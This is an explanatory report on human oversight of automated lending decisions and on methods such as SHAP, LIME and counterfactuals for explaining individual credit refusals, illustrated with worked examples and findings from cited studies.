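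Lenders can also refer cases in which the model's estimate is uncertain, and these are not always close to the cut-off. A model may estimate one applicant's risk at 8% from thousands of similar borrowers and another's at 3% from only a dozen. The second applicant has the better score, but their true risk could easily be 1% or 15%. Lenders can find such cases by training several models on different samples of the development data and referring applicants whose estimates differ widely between models. This doesn't help with the mistyped income, because all the models would rate someone earning £2,400 as a bad risk.

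The German lenders that Züger and colleagues studied use a traffic-light system for loan applications. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the loan officer asks a risk analyst to review the application. The analyst considers additional criteria and can decide largely independently of the system. According to the interviewees, the system uses fixed rules that reflect management's instructions, not machine learning.

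Staff can also take a case out of the automated process. One banker described parents on parental leave whose situation the system couldn't represent, so an employee suggested doing everything by hand. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension started. The payment easily covered the gap, but the rating system treated him as having no income. A yellow light would not necessarily have helped either applicant, since a system can rate a person with no income with high confidence. They needed an employee who understood their circumstances, and people who apply online may never speak to one. Züger and colleagues warn that with more automation, applicants could become the only people who check what goes into the system.

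### Which reviewer gets the case

A lender with several reviewers also has to decide who gets which case. Methods for "learning to defer" use past decisions to predict whether the software or a person is more likely to be right about each new case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one fraud analyst is better than the others at every kind of case, the early versions of these methods send that analyst every case, even though no one has time to review them all. The best analyst should instead get the cases the others are most likely to get wrong.

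Suppose two underwriters have time for one case each, and their chances of making a mistake are:

| | Routine application | Complicated application |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriter A | 5% | 10% |
| Underwriter B | 8% | 40% |

Underwriter A is better at both the routine and the complicated application. The expected number of mistakes is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 if A takes the routine one and 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 if A takes the complicated one.

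The lender also has to consider what each type of mistake costs. If a wrong approval costs £700 and a wrong refusal costs £60, an underwriter who wrongly approves 2% of cases and wrongly refuses 20% costs the lender 0.02 × £700 + 0.20 × £60 = £26 per case. Another who wrongly approves 6% and wrongly refuses 4% makes fewer than half as many mistakes but costs the lender £44.40 per case.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a method that takes account of both costs and workloads. It first learns from past cases how likely each reviewer is to make each kind of mistake. For this it needs only one reviewer's decision per case, which a bank would normally have. A solver then assigns the whole batch of cases at once. With the costs from the loan example, it would look for the assignment that minimises

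Σ xᵢⱼ × (700 × aᵢⱼ + 60 × rᵢⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if case i goes to reviewer j and 0 otherwise, aᵢⱼ is the probability that this reviewer wrongly approves the case, and rᵢⱼ is the probability that they wrongly refuse it. Each case goes to one decision-maker, and no reviewer exceeds their case limit. The software can be a decision-maker with no limit. If the lender can wait to collect a batch, assigning the cases together prevents the best reviewer from using up their time on easy cases before a hard one arrives.

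Alves, Leitão and colleagues tested the method on fraud detection with teams of nine synthetic analysts, which are programs that make mistakes in a set pattern. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) had already introduced a synthetic dataset of bank account fraud with 50 such analysts and 300 test scenarios, because no public dataset existed for this kind of research. Unlike people, synthetic analysts don't get tired or change their habits when all the easy cases go to someone else. The tests are therefore useful for comparing ways of assigning cases, but they can't show how much a team of real underwriters would improve.

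The method learns from cases with known outcomes, but a lender does not learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it has no direct way to estimate the wrong refusals in the formula. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* describes the same problem for fraud.

### Underwriters against software

Whether reviewers improve decisions is a separate question from how cases reach them. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which launched automated underwriting in 2013 and used it alongside its human underwriters. The experiment covered about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships, each with a 50% chance of going to the software. About 140,000 of the applications became loans.

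The software's loans made a profit 2.7 percentage points higher than the human underwriters' 26.4%, an increase of 10.2%. Its borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a reduction of 6.8%. The software charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest, which probably explains part of the extra profit. But higher interest would not by itself reduce defaults, so the software must also have chosen or structured its loans better.

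Jansen and colleagues trace some of the difference to the underwriters' incentives. Lenders compete for dealers' loans, and the lender in the study required a special exception and a higher interest rate for loans above 125% of the car's value. To win business, an underwriter could offer a risky borrower a competitive rate on a loan just under that threshold. Human underwriters made more loans just under the threshold, to riskier borrowers and at lower rates. After three years, the software's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the human underwriters' loans, and its profit advantage was 27.9%.

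The other explanation is complexity. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On risky and complex loans, the underwriters did much worse, while the software's results stayed relatively stable. This should worry a lender that refers its hardest cases to people. But the trial compared software working alone with underwriters who did the whole job, so it does not show what happens when an underwriter reviews the software's recommendation. It also measured profit per loan, and a process that makes fewer but more profitable loans can score higher on that measure while earning less in total.

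In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2020) studied why people struggle with complex files at a large Chinese small-business lender that assigned borrowers to loan officers at random. Liu trained one model to predict repayment and others to imitate each officer. In the repayment model, 147 variables had strong predictive power, but the officers used only between 25 and 56. They also overreacted to striking figures. Very bad accounting numbers were a real warning sign, appearing in the files of 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who didn't, but officers reduced loans to borrowers with such numbers by more than the risk justified. Liu estimated that using the repayment model to give larger loans to borrowers who were more likely to repay would raise the lender's profit by at least 38%.

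The officers still had information that the model lacked. Liu isolated the part of each decision that the recorded data could not explain and found that it strongly predicted how the loan turned out. From photos and phone calls, the officers had gathered soft information, meaning facts and impressions that don't fit into a data field. They gathered more of it after seeing an alarming number, probably because they asked about the number. Liu got the best results by training a model on loans handled by the officers most skilled at gathering this information. That model outperformed both the officers and the original software.

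### People who adjust the software's recommendation

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) came closer to testing human review in *Machine + Man*. They worked with 428 trade creditors, companies that let their customers pay for goods later. All used a platform whose neural network predicts late payment and recommends a credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider, set to the recommended limit, and told them to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other companies could also depart from the recommendation, but the increase in departures was 18% larger in the slider group.

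The slider group did better overall on customer payments and later credit scores. All of the improvement came from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones on social media, perhaps because the software had already found the available information about them.

The slider group did worse with customers that several suppliers were competing for, taking on more credit risk, but it also had a larger increase in orders. The extra risk may have been worthwhile, since a model that predicts late payment doesn't include the profit from new business. The experiment was short, and Costello was on the advisory board of the company that ran the platform.

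*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of officers who review an AI's recommendations. It studies another Chinese small-business lender, which let its AI decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023. A cap on interest rates then prevented the lender from charging risky borrowers enough, and the AI rejected so many of them that the business stopped growing as planned. The lender hired loan officers to make the final decisions. For each application, the AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve it, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. An officer then talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who brought in the application, and makes the decision.

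Chen and colleagues analysed about 18,500 loans from 2024. On average, the officers lent 27% more than the AI recommended, for eight months longer and at 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%. Their decisions reduced profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent. They increased profit on 52% of the loans, and the median effect was almost zero, but a small number of very bad decisions pulled the average down.

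The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of these loans, but for each refusal Chen and colleagues estimated what the lender would have earned by making the loan on the AI's suggested terms. Suppose the AI recommends refusing an applicant but suggests terms of 50,000 yuan at 24%, and the officer lends 100,000 yuan at 15%. If the borrower repays after a year, the officer has earned 15,000 yuan and the comparison credits the AI with 12,000. The officer appears to have added only 3,000, although the lender would have earned nothing by following the AI's recommendation. If the borrower defaults and the lender loses 60% of its money, the officer has lost 60,000 yuan and the comparison assigns the AI a loss of 30,000, although it recommended making no loan. The −0.5% is therefore weak evidence of whether overriding the refusals was wise. Chen and colleagues tried a different interest rate for the loans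 the AI had recommended refusing and reached the same conclusions about when officers do better or worse.

Those conclusions are more reliable than the average, because errors in the estimated AI profit probably have little to do with, say, the time of day. Chen and colleagues compared loans with and without various features, and found these differences in the officers' contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent:

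| Feature of the loan | Difference |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.9 |
| Officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.5 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.1 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.7 |
| Officer approved it in the last working hour on Friday | −0.6 |
| Borrower also had loans from other institutions | −1.4 |
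| Officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 |
| Officer approved it in the half hour before dinner | −0.4 |
| Officer approved it in one of the busiest hours | −0.2 |

The last two are signs of fatigue. Their effects are small and disappear when Chen and colleagues test all the features together, so the evidence that tired officers make worse decisions is weak. Complex files harmed decisions more. Pressure to meet targets also mattered, and the lender added to it with a large screen that showed everyone's approvals in real time.

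In July 2024 the lender began giving the default rate of an officer's past loans the same weight as the number of approvals. After that, soft information helped more, and the effects of shared origins and Friday afternoons faded. Officers who were behind their colleagues still did worse, and complex files became a bigger problem. Signs of fatigue appeared only in the second half of the year, possibly because officers were working harder on each decision.

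### Reviewing a discriminatory system

EU lawmakers also expect human reviewers to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, 705 from banking and the rest from hiring.

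The lending task was a game played for real money. 528 members of the public received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much, if anything, to send back. The researchers then trained two models to predict who would repay well. The "generic" model used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Each banker chose one borrower from each of 12 pairs, with help from one of the models or from neither. The researchers paid bankers according to what one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. They told bankers which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

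Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the full report on the experiment, give the bankers' average repayments separately:

| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers the bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Borrowers the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

The bankers without AI did no better than chance, and neither model helped the others because they mostly ignored it. Across both professions, participants chose the applicant with a much better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. The models' lead is probably exaggerated, since the researchers had trained them on the same 528 people.

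The results on discrimination combine bankers with hiring professionals. Without AI, participants overall slightly favoured women and Germans, though the bankers alone did not discriminate by gender or nationality. With the generic AI, participants chose fewer Italians and fewer women, but the accounts disagree on how far the gender shift went. In the conference paper, a bias against men became a bias against women, while in the full report's detailed analysis, the bias against men only shrank. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared, but participants' preferences about nationality still influenced their choices. Reviewers therefore rejected much of the generic AI's advice without correcting its discrimination.

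Participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. Despite the warning, those with the generic model rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair model. People who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A bank therefore can't find out whether its reviewers are independent just by asking them. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. This would also address a complaint from participants that they never learn whether their decisions were right.

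### Why reviewers agree or disagree with the software

Gaudeul and colleagues found "algorithm aversion", in which people disregard advice that is better than their own judgment. This is the opposite of automation bias, the usual worry about human review. The Chinese loan officers also often departed from the AI's decisions. How often they overturned its refusals is unknown, because Chen and colleagues had no data on the applications that officers turned down. Approving 11,000 applicants the AI had refused would mean overturning 55% of its refusals if it refused 20,000 people, but only 5.5% if it refused 200,000.

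Neither result rules out automation bias at a bank. The participants in the experiment made only 12 choices, had no queue of files, and did not have to justify overrides to a manager. At a bank, agreeing with the software is often quicker and safer.

Züger and colleagues describe what influences reviewers in German consumer lending. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people from banks, debt counselling, the credit bureau Schufa, the financial supervisor and elsewhere. One influence is how a bank treats mistakes, since staff who fear serious consequences for a single bad loan may be less willing to depart from the system. Pay is another, since an employee whose bonus depends on lending volume will probably take more risks than one paid for accurate forecasts. Staff also differ in how they see their job. Most of the interviewees considered human expertise superior,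 while others trusted the system because they thought it more objective.

Many didn't know what kind of system they were overseeing. Front-line employees called it AI, whereas managers explained that it only applied fixed rules. Someone who thinks the system has learned from thousands of similar cases may defer to its decision about a man with a severance payment, even though nobody wrote a rule for his situation. An experiment on loan decisions has tested whether showing reviewers the algorithm's rationale helps.

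The interviewees valued experience highly, but it can mislead. One adviser described a business customer who looked fine until a colleague in the credit department remembered an earlier default in the same industry and turned the customer down. At some banks, an employee's bad feeling about an applicant is enough for a refusal even when the figures look good. The applicant then has nothing to correct, and the bank will never learn whether the feeling was right.

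### Why the studies reach different results

The value of human review depends largely on whether the reviewer has information that the model lacks. The trade creditors improved on the model only for customers about whom little was public, and the Chinese officers did better when they had learned that a borrower's son would help with the interest. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's game saw the same six facts as the generic model and could add only their own preferences, so it's unsurprising that they didn't increase profit.

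This also helps to explain why people seem to be good at difficult cases in one study and bad at them in another. A case can be difficult because the file contains too little information or too much. If a firm has no public accounts, an underwriter can phone it and ask for its order book. But if a borrower has loans from four institutions, the underwriter has to work out what dozens of known numbers imply together, and software is better at that. A measure of model confidence may flag both kinds of case, and a lender that refers both to an underwriter will get good decisions on the first and possibly worse ones on the second.

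In most of these settings, reviewers' incentives work against good decisions. The car underwriters wanted to win business from dealers, and the Chinese officers wanted to keep up with their colleagues. The improvement after July 2024 suggests that these faults lie more in the job than in human judgment. Although software doesn't approve more loans on Friday afternoons, a lender can create similar incentive problems by training it on the wrong goal.

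The studies also differ in which outcomes they record. In the game, the researchers knew how much every borrower had repaid, including those nobody chose. The lenders' data cover only approved loans. If a Chinese officer refused an applicant whom the AI would have approved and who later went bankrupt, the data don't show the loss the officer prevented. They also omit good borrowers whom the officer turned away.

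None of these experiments tested the arrangement created by a score band or a yellow light, in which software decides the clear cases and people decide the doubtful ones. A lender could test it by letting the software decide a random half of the doubtful cases. It should compare profit per application, counting each refusal as zero, because it can then do the comparison without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. In the group with an 8% risk, where the software refuses everyone, the lender would need about 1,600 reviews to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of £8.72 per case at the usual 95% confidence level. The test would measure the effect on the lender's profit but not the harm to applicants wrongly refused by the software or the underwriter.

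### How much discretion reviewers should have

The case for discretion is strongest for applicants whose circumstances the data describe badly, such as the parents on leave or the small firm that isn't online. A reviewer can ask them questions that the software's designers didn't think of. In the only one of these experiments that randomly gave people more freedom to change a model's recommendation, they used it well overall. Chen and colleagues estimate that even the Chinese officers, who had poor incentives, improved more than half of their loans. People can also respond at once when conditions change, as that lender needed after the cap on interest rates. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a post from the institute behind the German study, calls human judgment indispensable in credit lending. The study can't support this claim because it has no data on how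 the loans performed. The study itself is more cautious and suggests comparing human oversight with full automation.

The evidence against discretion includes the largest trial, which found that people lent less profitably than software and did worst on the complex cases that lenders are most inclined to refer. Human mistakes can also be systematic. Underwriters favoured borrowers who helped them win business, and nationality influenced participants in the European experiment. Applicants have little protection against such preferences because they can affect every decision a reviewer makes without appearing in the file. Lenders could also collect much of what reviewers contribute as data for the model. If family support predicts repayment, the lender can ask about it on the form and use the model to weight the answer, although applicants may exaggerate once they know that it helps.

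The evidence favours letting reviewers add and correct facts over letting them reweigh the facts the model already has. An underwriter who finds that an income of £2,400 should be £24,000 can correct it and run the score again. For the man with the severance payment, there may be no field to correct, so someone still needs the authority to approve him. The lender should record the reason for such approvals and later check how the loans performed. It should also base at least part of its reviewers' pay on how their loans turn out, and send files that are merely complicated back to the software.

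## How explanations of single decisions are computed

An underwriter can correct a wrong input only after finding out that it affected the decision. With a points-based scorecard, the traditional kind of credit model, the underwriter can see this in the model. Each input is divided into bands, each band is worth a number of points, and the applicant's score is the total.

Developers usually start by calculating each band's weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the share of past defaulters who fall in that band divided by the share of other borrowers who do. If 30% of defaulters and 10% of other borrowers were using more than 80% of their card limit, the weight of evidence for that band is ln(30/10), or 1.10. A logistic regression then estimates how much each input should count when combined with the others, and the developers convert the results into points. In this example, more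 points mean lower risk.

Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 140. The official interpretation of Regulation B gives two example methods for picking the reasons, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe. The lender looks for the inputs on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark or for all applicants:

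| Input | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 25 | 45 | 20 | 65 | 40 |
| Missed payments | 35 | 65 | 30 | 68 | 33 |
| Age of oldest account | 30 | 40 | 10 | 42 | 12 |
| Recent credit applications | 50 | 52 | 2 | 55 | 5 |
| Total | 140 | 202 | 62 | 230 | 90 |

The first method gives missed payments as the main reason, and the second gives card utilisation, the share of the card limit in use. With either method, the shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between the applicant and the comparison group. The lender then looks up the reason code for each of the top few inputs.

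A drawback of this simplicity is that 85% utilisation gets the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year credit file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent late payments, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*.

### Boosted trees and neural networks

A boosted tree model adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each built to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree might use utilisation only for applicants with missed payments, so the same utilisation can add a lot of risk for one applicant and almost none for another. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, and the effect of one input can likewise depend on the others.

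These models can also use far more inputs. The research group FinRegLab and its Stanford partners built models of credit card default from a US credit bureau's records for *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). Their logistic regression used 44 inputs, while their boosted trees and larger neural network used 652.

Such a model has no table of points, so the lender has to run a second calculation to explain the model's result. The lender can choose from several methods for doing this.

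### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a credit model the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and a baseline.

Take a model with two inputs. The predicted risk of default is 10% with neither input known, 16% with card utilisation, 20% with missed payments and 34% with both. How much each input adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

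| Order | Utilisation adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 34 − 16 = 18 |
| Missed payments first | 34 − 20 = 14 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 10 | 14 |

The two attributions add up to 24 percentage points, the difference between 10% and 34%. On their own, the inputs add 6 and 10 points. Combining them adds another 8, which the method splits equally between them.

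For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group. Here v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Twenty inputs can form more than a million groups, so programs such as the widely used SHAP package use approximations or shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

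When two inputs affect a score only in combination, Shapley values split the effect equally between them, which can hide a useful reason. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment), but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. The first two inputs get Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting the utilisation alone would remove all 4, and if that figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

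Changing one input at a time and measuring the effect can miss inputs that contributed to the decision. If a model adds a single penalty when an applicant has either or both of two faults, an applicant with both keeps the penalty after fixing one, so this method gives both inputs a value of zero.

### The choice of baseline

A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the software substitutes values from other people and averages the resulting predictions. The 10% in the example is therefore the average prediction for a group of people that the lender chooses.

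Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with applicants who only just passed, most of whom also had missed payments but used little of their card limits. The four predictions might then be 7% with neither input, 25% with utilisation, 9% with missed payments and 34% with both. Utilisation now gets 21.5 points and missed payments get 5.5, so the main reason has changed even though the applicant and the model are the same.

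Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the main reason for a refusal changes with the comparison group, using simulated credit bureau data in which they knew every applicant's true risk. They explained each refusal twice, once by comparing the refused applicant with a random selection of applicants who had narrowly passed, and once with the most similar applicants who had narrowly passed. The main reason changed for 32% of refusals.

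One of these applicants had a recent account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of their available card credit. The random group's average utilisation was also 53%, and when the applicant was compared with that group, late payments were by far the largest reason. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but their average utilisation was 27%, so card borrowing became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant as an extreme case. When the comparison group stayed the same, explanations based on the fitted model and on the true risks gave the same main reason for 93% of applicants, so the choice of group mattered more than the model's errors.

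*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, uses a single approved applicant as the reference instead of a group. In its example, this applicant is at a favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line, because a refused applicant needs to know where the application fell short of approval, and a comparison with an excellent borrower doesn't show that. An underwriter considering an override needs the same information.

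### Correlated inputs

The software can fill in an unknown input with values from the whole group, or only from people who share the applicant's known inputs. Suppose a model uses only missed payments and predicts a 25% risk for people who have them and 5% for everyone else. A fifth of applicants have missed payments, so the average prediction is 9%. Among applicants with high utilisation, 60% have missed payments, so their average prediction is 17%.

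For an applicant with both problems, the software attributes 4 points to utilisation and 12 to missed payments if it draws missing values only from people who share the applicant's known values. If it draws them from all applicants, it attributes all 16 points to missed payments and none to utilisation.

The first answer credits an input that the model never uses, so it is unsuitable for a notice whose reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored. The second avoids this, but it can test a model on people who couldn't exist, such as someone with a £4,000 balance, a £5,000 limit and 10% utilisation.

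Sudjianto and Burakov deal with the impossible combinations by treating balance, limit and utilisation as one block that changes together. The lender has to form the blocks before the calculation, because adding up separate Shapley values afterwards doesn't generally give the same result. Blocks also prevent duplicate columns from hiding a problem. If the file recorded missed payments in five nearly identical columns, the 14 points for missed payments might be split into 2.8 each, and all five columns would rank below utilisation. But the applicant can't tell from a block's total whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

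### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, approximates the complex model with a simple one that only has to be accurate for data close to a single applicant's. The software creates perhaps 5,000 variations on the applicant's data and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the predictions, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. The formula gives a slope for each input, such as two extra points of risk for every ten points of utilisation.

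The slopes depend on how close the variations are to the applicant's values. Suppose a boosted tree model adds 12 points of risk once utilisation passes 40%, and the applicant is at 45%. If the variations run only from 42% to 48%, utilisation doesn't change the predictions and gets a slope of zero. If they run from 30% to 60%, it gets a positive slope.

LIME varies the inputs at random, so a second run can give a different explanation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists this instability among LIME's drawbacks, along with the amount of computation it requires and the need to fix the number of inputs in advance. LIME's linear formula may also fit the original model poorly. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, therefore advises checking how closely the formula reproduces the model around the case in question.

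### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "approved if utilisation were below 40%". The software takes the model, the applicant's data, the cut-off, and limits on which inputs may change and by how much. It then searches for a small change that brings the score past the cut-off. This kind of information might satisfy the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It could also prompt an underwriter to look at the payslip again, for example if the software reports that the applicant with a recorded income of £2,400 would have passed with £15,000.

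A single decision often has more than one possible explanation. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) describes a hospital patient for whom any one of five changes would have reversed the model's prediction. A lender that sends only one explanation has to decide which is most useful to the applicant.

The changes suggested to an applicant can also be impractical. FinRegLab asked technology companies to find a path to approval within a year for each of 3,000 applicants whose predicted default risk was above 10%, preferably with no more than four changes. For the logistic regression, the companies suggested an average of eight changes per applicant, which would have led to approval for 80% of them. For the boosted trees, they suggested an average of 62 changes, which would have led to approval for only 36%. One company reached 98% on the boosted trees, but with an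 average of 235 changes. For every kind of model, many of the suggested changes were also larger than any in the historical data.

Even a feasible change may not have the predicted effect, because the calculation usually holds everything else constant. For example, an applicant who pays off a card with a personal loan lowers one debt and raises another.

### Models built to be interpretable

A lender can avoid computing a separate explanation by restricting the model to a form that people can read directly, such as an additive model or a decision tree small enough to print on a page. An additive model learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, like a scorecard with smooth curves in place of bands. Developers can also constrain a model so that another missed payment never lowers the predicted risk. This rule prevents some absurd reasons for decisions, but a large boosted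 model that follows it still needs a method such as SHAP to explain them.

An additive model uses the same data as any other model and produces a prediction together with the exact contribution of each part. With too many parts, the model becomes hard to understand, since nobody can take in 652 curves. If two inputs overlap, the model may also count one of them in the wrong direction. For example, it might treat a high card balance as favourable because utilisation already accounts for the risk. The explanation would describe the model correctly, but "balance too low" would be a baffling reason for a refusal. An additive model also misses the effects of combinations, such as the extra 8 points in the Shapley example, unless the developers add a term for that pair of inputs.

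### Faithfulness to the model

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its result. One test keeps only the inputs listed in the explanation and checks whether the score stays high. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the score falls. A third checks whether the attributions predict how the score changes when the inputs vary. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

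Suppose a model starts at a predicted risk of 5%, adds 20 points if the applicant has missed payments, a court judgment or both, and adds 5 points for high utilisation. An applicant with all three has a predicted risk of 30%. One explanation lists only missed payments, and another lists only utilisation. If the tester keeps only the listed input, the predicted risk is 25% for the first explanation and 10% for the second, so the first looks better. If the tester removes only the listed input, the risk stays at 30% for the first because of the court judgment and falls to 25% for the second, so the second looks better.

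Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. An underwriter looking for wrong data mostly needs to know whether correcting an input would change the decision, which favours the removal test.

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still seem odd because the model behaves oddly. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the applicant whose main reason changed had a credit file more than 24 years old, and its age counted against approval in one of the two comparisons. They had built the simulation so that younger files carry less risk at high utilisation. An underwriter who saw the file's age given as a reason might suspect the explanation, but any fault would be in the model.

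On card fraud, *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques* (2026) found that SHAP did better than LIME, although LIME took less time once set up. The most direct test on credit decisions is still FinRegLab's, in which companies' tools and free software each picked the four inputs that did most to cause a refusal. For the first check, the researchers looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on those four inputs. If the four really drove the refusal, the model should refuse these people too. For the second, they changed the four inputs, in a favourable direction where possible, and ran the model again. The average results for the boosted trees and the larger neural network were:

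| How the tool picked the four inputs | Similar applicants the model would accept | Change in predicted risk | Refusals that became approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The SHAP tools clearly found inputs connected with the refusals, while LIME was only slightly better than chance. LIME did better on the logistic regression, where 18% of similar applicants would have passed for the inputs it chose, compared with 27% for random inputs. This makes sense because LIME's linear formula suits a model that is close to linear.

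Tools that ranked SHAP values by size and ignored their sign did worse than those that used only positive values, probably because a large negative value belongs to an input that helped the applicant. A lender could easily ignore the sign by mistake when setting up its software, and the resulting notice would list one of the applicant's strengths as a reason for refusal.

Changing four inputs reversed few refusals, even with the best tools. FinRegLab explains that each of several hundred inputs has little effect alone and that related inputs need to move together. The study examined only the inputs, not the reason codes that applicants would receive. Lenders use their own judgment to match inputs to codes, so a correct list of inputs could still lead to a vague or misleading notice.

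### Stability under small changes

If two applicants are almost identical, or the lender explains the same decision twice, the reasons given should be much the same. Some differences are only random noise from the software. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this noise by repeating each explanation on unchanged data with different random seeds. It counts a later change as large only if it exceeds 95% of the changes produced by repetition alone. A bank could use the same check before investigating why the reasons given to an applicant had changed.

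Stability depends on the model as well as the method. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations on a public set of German loans, with higher scores meaning more stable. The scores were 0.79 for a random forest, which averages many independently built trees, and 0.64 for one brand of boosted trees. LIME scored lower than SHAP, but *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), which used a different measure on German credit data, rated LIME the most stable of six methods. A claim that one method is more stable therefore means little without the measure. Stability is also not useful by itself, since a program that gave income as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable even when the reason was wrong.

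Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted tree models on the same data from 30,000 Taiwanese card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, but how consistently they ranked an input by SHAP value depended on how important the input was. A lender that retrains its model could therefore give the same applicant different reasons with no change in the data or in accuracy.

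### Agreement between methods

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) used SHAP and LIME to rank the inputs to a credit model by overall importance. The two methods had eight of their top ten inputs in common, but they put only 20 of the 28 pairs of those eight in the same order, compared with an average of 14 by chance. LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP. On the German loans, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* found that LIME and the SHAP methods had only six of their top ten inputs in common.

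These rankings are averages over many applicants. For single refusals, FinRegLab found much less agreement. On the complex models, two tools that both used the largest positive SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Sorting the inputs into 14 broader categories, such as credit utilisation or severe delinquency, raised the SHAP figure to 2.25. Some of the disagreement is therefore between inputs that mean nearly the same thing and would disappear in the reason codes, but much of it would remain.

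When explanation methods disagree, at least one is wrong or they measure different things, as with the two baselines for the scorecard. The disagreement alone doesn't show which is the case, or which method is wrong. Agreement between methods doesn't prove they are accurate, just as agreement between two reviewers doesn't.

### Stability over time

Overall feature rankings often change slowly. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) trained a model on US consumer loans made up to 2016 and found a correlation of 0.996 between the model's SHAP feature rankings for 2017 and 2018. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found more movement, with rank correlations between years of 0.76 to 0.91. Income and employment became more influential in downturns, which may be a sensible response to the economy rather than a fault in the explanations.

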